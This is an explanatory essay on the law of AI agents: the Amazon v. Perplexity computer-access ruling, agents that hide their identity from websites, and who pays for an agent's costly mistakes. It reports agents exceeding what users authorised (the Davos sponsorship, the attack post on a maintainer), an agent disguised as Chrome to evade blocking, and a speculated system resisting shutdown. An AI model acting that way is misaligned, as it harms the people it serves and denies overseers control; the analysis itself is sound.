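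Courts rarely had to choose between an account holder's permission and a website's objection. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they open files or databases that are closed to them, but not if they misuse information they were allowed to see. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data from a website isn't access without authorisation. Neither ruling fits an agent that a customer has let into a password-protected account.

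In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled on a company whose site showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, Power Ventures caused messages to be sent within Facebook to its users' friends. It carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the rule is that a website may revoke a third party's access even if users voluntarily shared their login details. No court had applied this rule to an AI agent before Amazon sued Perplexity.

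### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, in 2025. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* describes how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome or Safari. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive the pages, including some from the user's private account, only as screenshots.

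Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. The Assistant kept shopping there without identifying itself as an agent. A browser can send a "user-agent string", a short text identifying the visiting software to a website, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal an active agent. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that the two companies agreed on a pause in 2024 and that Perplexity later disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

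Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order meant to apply while the case continues. Relying on *Power Ventures*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes, the users' consent made no difference to her. She had earlier indicated that it was a close call. A series of stays put the injunction on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

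### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 4 August three appeals judges cancelled the injunction. They asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. If Perplexity hadn't, the CFAA claim against it would fail whether or not Amazon had authorised the access. They didn't decide whether the user's permission or Amazon's mattered more.

The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The Ninth Circuit therefore ruled out the Assistant as the one accessing Amazon's computers, calling it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left the user and Perplexity. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a folder. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but its servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges held that these activities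 alone didn't amount to entry, so the user was the one who had entered, with the Assistant's help.

Amazon reasonably answered that Perplexity does more than supply a browser that fills in a delivery address, which was Perplexity's comparison. Perplexity itself said that the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper, and Perplexity's servers direct it from page to page. The judges conceded that the Assistant seemed to do more than a browser extension in an earlier case, which had only copied data that Facebook sent to its users, but they still thought that Perplexity's part did not amount to entry.

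The judges' treatment of *Power Ventures* is the least convincing part of the opinion. They wrote that the cases differ in several respects, but the only difference they spelled out is that the 2016 court had assumed access without discussing it. They also admitted that the earlier court's description implied that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's servers. The older ruling therefore still stands, and a website whose case resembles Facebook's can rely on it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but likewise says it falls short of the outright reversal some had hoped for.

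The judges also drew support from the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and its words mean the same thing in a civil case. If Perplexity had committed a crime by entering Amazon's store, a customer who asked it to buy toothpaste might have aided or conspired in that crime. The judges doubted that Congress meant to expose shoppers to prosecution.

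The court named the user as the one who enters, which makes the user the obvious target for a claim if Amazon's refusal makes the entry unauthorised. The court didn't rule on whether it does. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring such claims against users. The court's remarks about ordinary shoppers suggest that Amazon would lose, but they are not a ruling on that question.

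Amazon also lost under California's computer-access law, although that law's wording is more favourable to its case. The law covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, which Perplexity's instructions arguably do. The judges said briefly that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

### What the ruling left open

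The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. It left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. It also left open tort claims, which are civil claims for wrongs other than breaking a contract. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

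The footnote may matter most to ordinary customers. Someone who sends an agent to a store that bans agents may not be hacking but could still be breaching a contract, and the store could try to close their account. Perplexity's own liability would depend on what it agreed to and on claims the court didn't consider. The ruling also doesn't settle who pays for a mistaken purchase.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the August ruling stands.

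The lawsuit continued in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The complaint relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling relied on an agreed account of how Comet connects to Amazon, so proof that this account was wrong would remove much of the ruling's basis.

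*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. If employees entered the store themselves, Perplexity could hardly argue that its customers had done it. According to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), by 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit and allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, though Amazon could still lose them.

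### Would the ruling cover other agents?

Many agents could do the same shopping with a different design. Two variants show which parts of the reasoning depend on how Comet is built.

**An agent on the provider's own servers.** Suppose the browser runs in the provider's data centre, and the user only types a request into an app. The provider's computers would then contact Amazon directly, so Perplexity would lose the fact that helped it most. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Eric Tung, one of the judges at the June hearing, suggested viewing the case as one in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity enters. That description would fit this design. It would also be harder to argue that *Power Ventures* doesn't apply.

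The provider could still argue that its user was the one who acted. Goldman points to the *Cablevision* case, in which a company recorded television programmes for customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button, so owning the machine does not always determine who acted. The comparison is weaker for an agent that decides a lot by itself, because pressing "record" has one predictable result, whereas an agent chooses its own route through a store.

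Many designs will fall between these two. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce concert tickets. As he understands the murky facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG routed their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. He expects courts to look closely at this kind of help, and fears inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits.

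**An agent that acts on a schedule.** Suppose the agent runs on the user's computer, as Comet does, with a standing instruction to buy coffee on Amazon whenever the price falls below $10, and it buys some one night while the user is asleep. The user's browser still makes the connection, and the user chose the store, the product and the price. This resembles a standing order at a bank, and the court's reasoning should mostly hold.

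The user's intent becomes doubtful as the instruction gets vaguer. A user who says "keep the kitchen stocked" may never have thought of Amazon. The statute requires intentional access, and it is hard to say that this user intended to enter that store on that night. Possibly nobody did, in which case nobody broke the statute. Amazon would probably reply that the provider intended it, because the provider built software that chooses which stores to enter and kept it running after Amazon had objected. John Hinderaker, another of the judges, asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. The court did not have to answer, because it treated the Assistant as a tool.

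If an agent runs on a schedule and the store displays a warning that agents are not allowed, the agent may be the only one to see it, and the user may unknowingly break the store's rules every night.

| Part of the reasoning | Agent on the provider's servers | Scheduled agent on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a tool, not a person | Holds | Holds |
| The provider's computers never contact the website | Fails | Holds |
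| The user directs the visit | Holds if the user asked for it | Holds for a specific instruction, doubtful for a vague one |
| Courts resolve real ambiguity against criminal liability | Holds, but the wording may be less ambiguous | Holds |
| Liability could turn ordinary users into criminals | Holds | Holds, and the user may not even know about the visit |

A website would have its best case against an agent that both runs on the provider's servers and decides for itself when to visit. The only part of the ruling that would still help the defence is the court's reluctance to criminalise ordinary behaviour. That matters in a CFAA case, but it would help much less against a claim for breach of contract.

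### Should a website be able to say no?

Amazon's case begins with security. Its customers' accounts contain addresses, payment details and past orders, and prompt injection can manipulate an agent that reads untrusted web pages. Agents also make it harder to tell shoppers from machines. Amazon says it must filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers for showing their ads, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon also wants to control how it presents its store. An agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, and a disappointed customer may blame Amazon.

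The appeals court found the evidence for these harms thin. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce the security risks and that Perplexity had since addressed any that existed. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. The judges called the damage to the shopping experience abstract, and thought it equally unclear how much users would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. But the judges were assessing one product on limited evidence. The general worry is sound, and a store can't inspect every agent its customers use.

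Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse. It launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Perplexity claims that Amazon objects to Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports. Amazon probably wants both to protect customers from careless agents and to keep out competitors. Refusing access can do both, so an outsider can't easily tell which motive explains a particular refusal.

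The civil-liberties groups that supported Perplexity care about more than shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University considers the ruling a win for users' control over their own information and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. EFF, a digital rights group, says that programmers who build tools for using websites in new ways regularly worry about the CFAA. These groups object mainly to the use of a criminal law that can send people to prison, which a store doesn't need in order to close a customer's account.

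Contracts have drawbacks too. Goldman warns that if every website could set binding conditions on access, people would have to check whether they were allowed to visit each one, and could become liable by accident. Agents would make this worse, since they may visit dozens of sites for one request. But Amazon's refusal was clear, and Goldman sees a case for letting the law support a refusal like that, though he expects no easy answer.

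The user's case for letting an agent in is strongest when the agent does only what the user could do by hand, in the user's own account and at a human pace. The website has a better case for refusing when an agent collects other people's data, puts a heavy load on the site's computers or stores passwords insecurely. A blanket ban or a blanket right of entry would treat all these situations alike.

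### Why would an agent identify itself?

A store can block an agent with a simple automatic rule if the agent identifies itself in its user-agent string. An agent that looks like an ordinary browser is harder to block, because the store has to guess from its behaviour and may block human customers by mistake. Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

Suppose a store refuses all agents and detects 30 per cent of those that hide. An agent that identifies itself completes none of its purchases there, while one that hides completes 70 per cent. Customers want an agent that works, so a company that discloses its agent would lose business to one that doesn't. The August ruling did little to change this, because it depended on who entered Amazon's computers, and Perplexity's failure to disclose its agent didn't change the answer to that question.

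Websites can block agents even when the agents don't identify themselves. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta that Amazon says doesn't identify itself while browsing. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message that unauthorised agents violate the conditions the users had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon also alleged that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Meta declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

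Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison is imperfect, because a customer's agent uses the customer's own account, much as a human assistant might. A rule could also separate Amazon's two demands by requiring an agent to identify itself without giving the store an unlimited right to refuse it. The store could still limit how fast the agent works, ask the customer to confirm a purchase, or block an agent with a known security flaw.

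As long as disclosing an agent gets it banned, companies have little reason to adopt even a very good technical identifier. Third parties with no interest in blocking agents may lose the most. The designer's client, for example, might have phoned or worded his email differently if he had known that software would answer it.

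## Who answers for what an agent does?

When an AI agent makes an expensive mistake, its user will usually have to pay first and may struggle to recover the money from the companies behind the agent. Most American states treat software that makes contracts as a tool of the person using it. Suppliers often disclaim responsibility for what their agents do, product liability law rarely covers purely financial losses, and many insurance policies don't mention AI. A court can often decide who pays without deciding who is to blame, even if, as some philosophers argue, it would be unfair to blame anyone for what a learning machine does.

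### A thousand chairs

*The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a hypothetical agent that misreads an instruction to buy ten chairs at $100 each and buys one chair a thousand times. Suppose the user is a small architecture firm whose office manager typed the instruction on a Friday evening. The deployer sells the purchasing assistant she used, the developer built the model inside it, and the seller is an online furniture store. By Saturday morning, the agent has spent $100,000 instead of $1,000 and ordered 990 chairs the firm doesn't need.

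The final loss may be well below $99,000. If the store takes back the extra chairs for a 20 per cent fee (an assumed figure), the firm loses $19,800 plus the cost of shipping them. A consumer in the European Union could return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but a business has to rely on the store's terms or goodwill.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a New York Times report of a similar real case from early 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

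Who should pay for the chairs depends partly on why the agent kept buying. The same thousand orders could have several causes:

| Why the agent kept ordering | Who looks most responsible |
|---|---|
| The model misunderstood a clear instruction | The developer, or the deployer if it didn't test the model properly |
| The assistant didn't record completed purchases, so the agent started again each time | The deployer |
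| The store's website showed an error message after every successful order | The store |
| The office manager had switched off a spending limit to get an earlier order through | The architecture firm |

A log of the instructions and tool calls would often show which explanation is right. Yao wants courts to use such logs as their main evidence and to look for the point where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In the chair case, that point is the eleventh order. But the log will usually be on the deployer's computers, which puts the firm at a disadvantage if it and the deployer end up in court.

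### Does the firm have to pay the store?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, makes it hard for the firm to argue that no contract exists. Every American state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The official comments call such a program a tool and say that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so a contract can form even though the office manager was asleep.

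The drafters assumed that these programs would stay within preset limits. But they also foresaw that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested in their comments that courts could then interpret the existing definition of an electronic agent to take the new abilities into account. The comments would count against the firm if it argued that a law written for simple ordering programs shouldn't cover its assistant.

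UETA does protect some people who make mistakes. If someone types 1,000 instead of 100 while dealing with another party's machine, and the machine offers no chance to correct the error, that person can cancel by acting promptly and returning the goods unused. This doesn't help the architecture firm, because its own machine made the mistake. Under the comments, errors by the buyer's software are mainly a matter for the ordinary law of mistake, which sometimes lets a buyer escape a contract if the seller had reason to know something was wrong.

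A single order for one chair gives the store no reason for suspicion. Five hundred identical orders from one account in an hour should, but the store's checkout is software too, and perhaps nobody was watching it. Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked mainly at what the programmer on the winning side had known, and held that the trades were binding. Those programs followed fixed rules. A programmer's knowledge is a much weaker guide to the behavior of a language model, which may place orders that none of its builders had considered.

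The firm may also run out of time to cancel the orders. Under UETA, a message counts as received once it enters the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has seen it. If the store allows free cancellation for two hours after each confirmation, that period could end for most of them before the office manager wakes up.

### What if the buyer had been a person?

If a human clerk had placed the orders, the firm could have argued that he had no authority to buy more than ten chairs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal (the person or firm represented) gives the agent, from ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe the agent has permission. The clerk had actual authority to buy the first ten chairs. Because the firm gave him its account and payment card, the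 store could reasonably have believed he also had permission to buy an eleventh, and perhaps a fiftieth, but hardly a nine-hundredth.

If a court held the firm responsible for only a hundred of the chairs, the firm would have to pay for those and the store would have to take back the other 900. The store could then sue the clerk for acting as if he had the firm's permission.

An AI agent doesn't fit these rules. Kolt cites the standard American definition of agency, which requires the agent to consent to act for the principal, and software can't legally consent. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that an AI agent's freedom of action weakens the control a principal is supposed to have. Courts could apply the rules by analogy, which would help the firm because it could argue that the agent, like a clerk and unlike a tool, had exceeded its authority. But the store would then have no one to sue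 for the other 900 orders. The law of mistake may lead to a similar result more easily, since it also depends on what the store had reason to notice.

AI agents aren't agents in law, but Kolt finds the comparison useful for identifying what can go wrong when someone delegates work. He discusses the risk that an agent hands work on to others, and three other problems that also arise with human agents and are relevant to the chairs.

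Information asymmetry means that the agent knows things the principal doesn't. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), summarizing Kolt's argument, explains that a human agent has to disclose important facts, but it is difficult to say what an AI agent knows or should know. The purchasing assistant, for example, had received a thousand confirmations but may never have added them up.

**Discretionary authority.** Even an exact instruction leaves choices to the agent. "Buy ten chairs at $100 each" doesn't specify which store to use or what to do if an order seems to fail. If the agent kept ordering because it thought earlier attempts had failed, the mistake came from a choice the office manager didn't know she had left to it.

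A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests first. If the deployer earns a commission on every chair the assistant buys for the firm, it gains from an assistant that is quick to buy, and the firm might never find out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the law has to place the duty on someone else, such as the deployer.

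Delegation to people also works because they have something to lose. After twenty orders, a clerk would probably have started to worry about his job. DeBardeleben argues that an AI system has no career or professional standing to protect, and that prison can't deter it. It also has no money to compensate anyone. Legal liability can therefore influence its behaviour only if the organisations that build and use it respond to the threat of a lawsuit by taking precautions before the agent acts. For the purchasing assistant, these might include a spending limit and a separate program that checks for repeated orders.

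DeBardeleben also considers whether future systems could have a stake in the outcome, such as an interest in continuing to run. Penalties might then deter them, but a system that wanted to keep running might also hide its defects or resist being shut down. That risk seems too great to accept just to prevent a purchase of a few hundred chairs, especially when a spending limit would prevent it.

Much of this debate relies on English and American agency law. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* criticises the literature for neglecting civil law and other legal traditions, so the answers may differ in countries such as France or Japan.

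### Can the firm recover its loss?

The firm's most obvious claim is against the deployer, but their contract probably favours the deployer. *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that suppliers typically provide software "as is". Many AI contracts also tell customers not to rely on the system's outputs, and with an agent, this can extend to its actions. Customers may then bear the whole loss even if they set up the agent correctly. *What Are Agentic AI Systems?*, by the law firm Lathrop GPM, reviews the terms of several agent platforms and finds that most have only standard disclaimers and few address questions of agency.

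Contracts often limit damages as well. If the deployer's liability is capped at a year's subscription, say $2,400, the firm would still lose $17,400 of the $19,800 after winning its case. Mayer Brown expects customers to claim gross negligence to recover more than the cap. That argument would be strong if the deployer had ignored earlier complaints about repeated orders. A single programming error is more likely to count as ordinary carelessness, which wouldn't lift the cap.

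The firm probably has no contract with the developer, so it would have to rely on negligence or product liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out the requirements for negligence in British law: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused harm and loss. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which is difficult to show when an agent makes hundreds of decisions after one instruction. A user can foresee that an agent told to send an email will write and send one, but can't predict every step of a longer task. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that negligence claims against users will become easier as the risks of agents become better known.

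Yao discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's suggestion to ask whether the general type of failure was foreseeable, rather than the exact mistake. This test works well for the chairs. Nobody could have predicted that the assistant would fail on that particular Friday, but anyone who builds purchasing software should expect that it might repeat an order. Yao accepts that the test helps show somebody owed a duty of care, but thinks it gives a court no way to divide the fault among several parties.

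The firm faces a bigger obstacle because American and English courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses and expect businesses to deal with such losses in their contracts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools for harm caused by AI and need only careful adaptation. That is convincing for a self-driving car that hits a cyclist, but less so for an agent that spends too much, because the existing rules often leave that loss with the customer.

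Under product liability, a claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. In American design-defect cases, however, courts often come close to asking about carelessness anyway. *Operational Agency* reports that American courts often refuse to treat software as a product. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a companion chatbot to proceed. According to *Operational Agency*, this ruling is unlikely to help much with purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike features at issue in that case.

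The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems. It makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault, even when the defects arise because a system learns after its release. If a claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that member states have until December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December of that year.

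The architecture firm would still get nothing under the directive. The directive compensates individuals, not companies, and covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. An individual who had ordered the chairs for her home couldn't claim either, because her loss would be purely financial. She might have a claim if the agent had destroyed her family photos while trying to free up storage. The directive therefore helps least with agents that buy things, send messages or sign contracts, unless their mistakes cause a harm it covers.

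### Can anyone blame the AI?

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was one of the first cases about a company's responsibility for what its AI tells customers. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could book at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

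The case is a useful warning to companies, but a limited precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave Moffatt information, and he bought the tickets himself. The claim was against the company that put the chatbot on its website, so the tribunal didn't have to divide the loss among a user, a deployer and a developer.

Some later rulings come closer to these questions, but none decides who pays for an agent's mistaken purchase. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against a maker of recruitment software, on the theory that employers had made the company their agent by delegating hiring decisions to it. A software supplier may therefore be an agent in law even though its software isn't. The appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* called Perplexity's shopping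 assistant a tool, but only under computer-access law.

California has rejected by statute the kind of argument Air Canada made. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing, and it forbids them to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the architecture firm sued the deployer in California, the deployer couldn't defend itself by saying that the assistant had decided to buy the chairs on its own.

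The deployer could still use any other defence. The law expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, but it does not set out how to divide the loss. The deployer might say that the office manager had switched off the spending limit, that the store should have stopped the orders, or that nobody could have foreseen such a failure. That last argument comes close to the forbidden one, because an agent's autonomy is often the reason its actions are hard to foresee. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written before the law passed, recognises that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame to autonomous systems.

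Private arbitrators, rather than courts, may decide many of these cases. In *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, the American arbitration body AAA-ICDR expects disputes in which nobody can clearly explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. It presents a paper in which its president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman argue that the market probably won't create the necessary legal infrastructure by itself. AAA-ICDR sells dispute resolution, so it has an interest in predicting such disputes, but the Davos case shows how easily they can arise. Because arbitration is usually private, it may settle many cases without producing rulings that other firms can rely on.

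### Would insurance cover the chairs?

The architecture firm's insurance might not help either. The Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don't* (2026), an account of a discussion among companies' senior lawyers, reports that much of the insurance market neither expressly covers nor expressly excludes losses caused by AI, so whether an insurer pays will depend on how it classifies the loss afterwards. The lawyers advise against assuming that a policy covers AI just because it doesn't exclude it.

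They recommend checking four kinds of policy. A general liability policy usually covers injury to other people and damage to their property, and the thousand chairs caused neither. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks and system failures, but the assistant logged in with a valid password and every system worked. Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against a company's managers, so it would matter only if someone sued them. The firm's owners might do so, for example, because the managers let an agent use the company card without a limit.

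The best match is probably the deployer's own technology errors and omissions policy, which covers claims by customers over faulty products and services. But that insurer generally pays only if the deployer is legally liable, and the deployer's contract with the firm disclaims most of that liability, which protects the insurer too.

Some insurers have started to address AI explicitly. Since January 2026, American insurers that use standard policy forms from the data company Verisk have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Other insurance covers AI failures. In 2025, a start-up called Armilla launched insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy would suit a deployer whose assistant used to handle orders correctly but got worse after an update, and would be less useful if the assistant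 had always been likely to fail in this way.

Underwriters are also asking companies how they control their AI systems, and some adjust the price, the overall limit or the sublimit (a lower maximum for one kind of loss) depending on the answers. This could prevent more losses than lawsuits do, because an insurer that charges less when agents have spending limits gives every customer a reason to set them, including those who have never had an accident.

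### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We usually hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its behaviour by learning, they may be unable to predict its actions even in principle. Matthias concluded that blaming them would then be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame either.

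This describes the architecture firm's position quite well. The chairs are still arriving, but each party has a reasonable excuse. The office manager gave a clear instruction, the deployer may have tested its assistant carefully, and the developer couldn't know what someone would use its model to buy.

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes how Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided the problem into four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent future harm. John Danaher adds a "retribution gap" in criminal law, where people want to punish someone but can't find anyone who deserves it. Peter Königs questions whether such gaps are a real problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga place him among the writers who think existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty.

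Königs' doubts are most persuasive when the loss is money. The architecture firm wants $19,800, and a court can order a company to pay that without finding that anyone behaved badly. Blame matters more in a case like that of Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked in a post. A payment might have compensated him for some of the harm, but he may also have wanted somebody to admit that publishing the post was wrong. An anonymous operator who hadn't read it was poorly placed to do that.

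In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law can get around the problem by holding the people who build and use AI systems to objective standards, which are based on how someone should have behaved rather than what they intended. In the case of the purchasing assistant, a court would ask whether a reasonable company would sell such an agent without a check for repeated orders, and whether a reasonable firm would give it a payment card without a limit. The court wouldn't need to work out what the assistant "wanted" or whether anyone had expected a thousand orders. Duties under AI regulation may also influence what courts consider reasonable.

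American judges have a well-known test for such questions, which Judge Learned Hand suggested in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a check for repeated orders costs the deployer $30,000 a year to build and run. The deployer has 50,000 customers, one in 10,000 suffers such a failure each year, and each failure costs $19,800. The expected loss is 5 × $19,800, or $99,000 a year, so a reasonable deployer would build the check. If only one customer in 100,000 suffered a failure, the expected loss would be $9,900 and leaving out the check might be reasonable.

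In the second case nobody was negligent, but the customer still lost $19,800. Objective standards therefore narrow the gap without closing it. A legislature could close it by making deployers pay for such losses regardless of fault. Deployers would then pass on the cost to all their customers through slightly higher prices, so careful customers would subsidise careless ones unless deployers could charge more to those who switched off their spending limits.

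### Can a theorem show that accountability is impossible?

Tibebu and Shemtaga make a much stronger claim than Matthias. They say they have proved that once AI agents become autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility can meet four basic conditions. Their theorem is about groups in which people and AI agents influence one another, and it gives each member a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. The conditions are:

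- **Attributability:** only members whose actions affected the outcome can receive a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** a member's share can't exceed the probability that the member could have assigned to the outcome when acting.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member receives more than a token share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The paper measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. *Executive autonomy* is how often the agent does things its supervisor wouldn't approve, and *epistemic autonomy* is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second has an autonomy score of 0.4. Λ is the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents that form a feedback loop with at least one person. If the smallest such loop has n members, then by the theorem the conditions can't all hold when Λ is greater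 than 1 − 1/n. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

According to an earlier result in the paper, no member of the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. No member's share of responsibility can then exceed 1 − Λ, so the n shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 above the threshold. Nobody outside the loop can take the rest, because the theorem concerns outcomes that only members of the loop affect. With three members and Λ = 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3, for a total of at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

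The proof also assumes that each AI agent behaves like a mixture of a program that follows human wishes and one that acts independently of them, although the paper includes a version of the proof with a weaker requirement. The loop must settle into a single stable pattern, and the connections between its members can't change during the period studied. Finally, a member must have some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if it has some influence on it.

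None of the paper's three worked examples crosses the threshold. In a hospital where a doctor works with two AI systems, Λ is 0.175 and the threshold is about 0.667. A group of financial traders and trading agents comes close, at 0.621, and crosses the threshold only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its autonomy to 0.7. In a government office where officials review everything the AI produces and send nothing back, there is no loop, so the theorem doesn't apply. Tibebu and Shemtaga also test 3,000 computer-generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent. The numbers don't come from real deployments.

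The theorem wouldn't apply to the chairs example either. The office manager gave one instruction and went home, so there was no feedback between her and the agent. If she had stayed to answer its questions, the two would have formed a loop with a threshold of 0.5. Under the theorem, a problem can therefore arise when a person supervises an agent but not when the agent runs unattended, which is odd for a theory of accountability.

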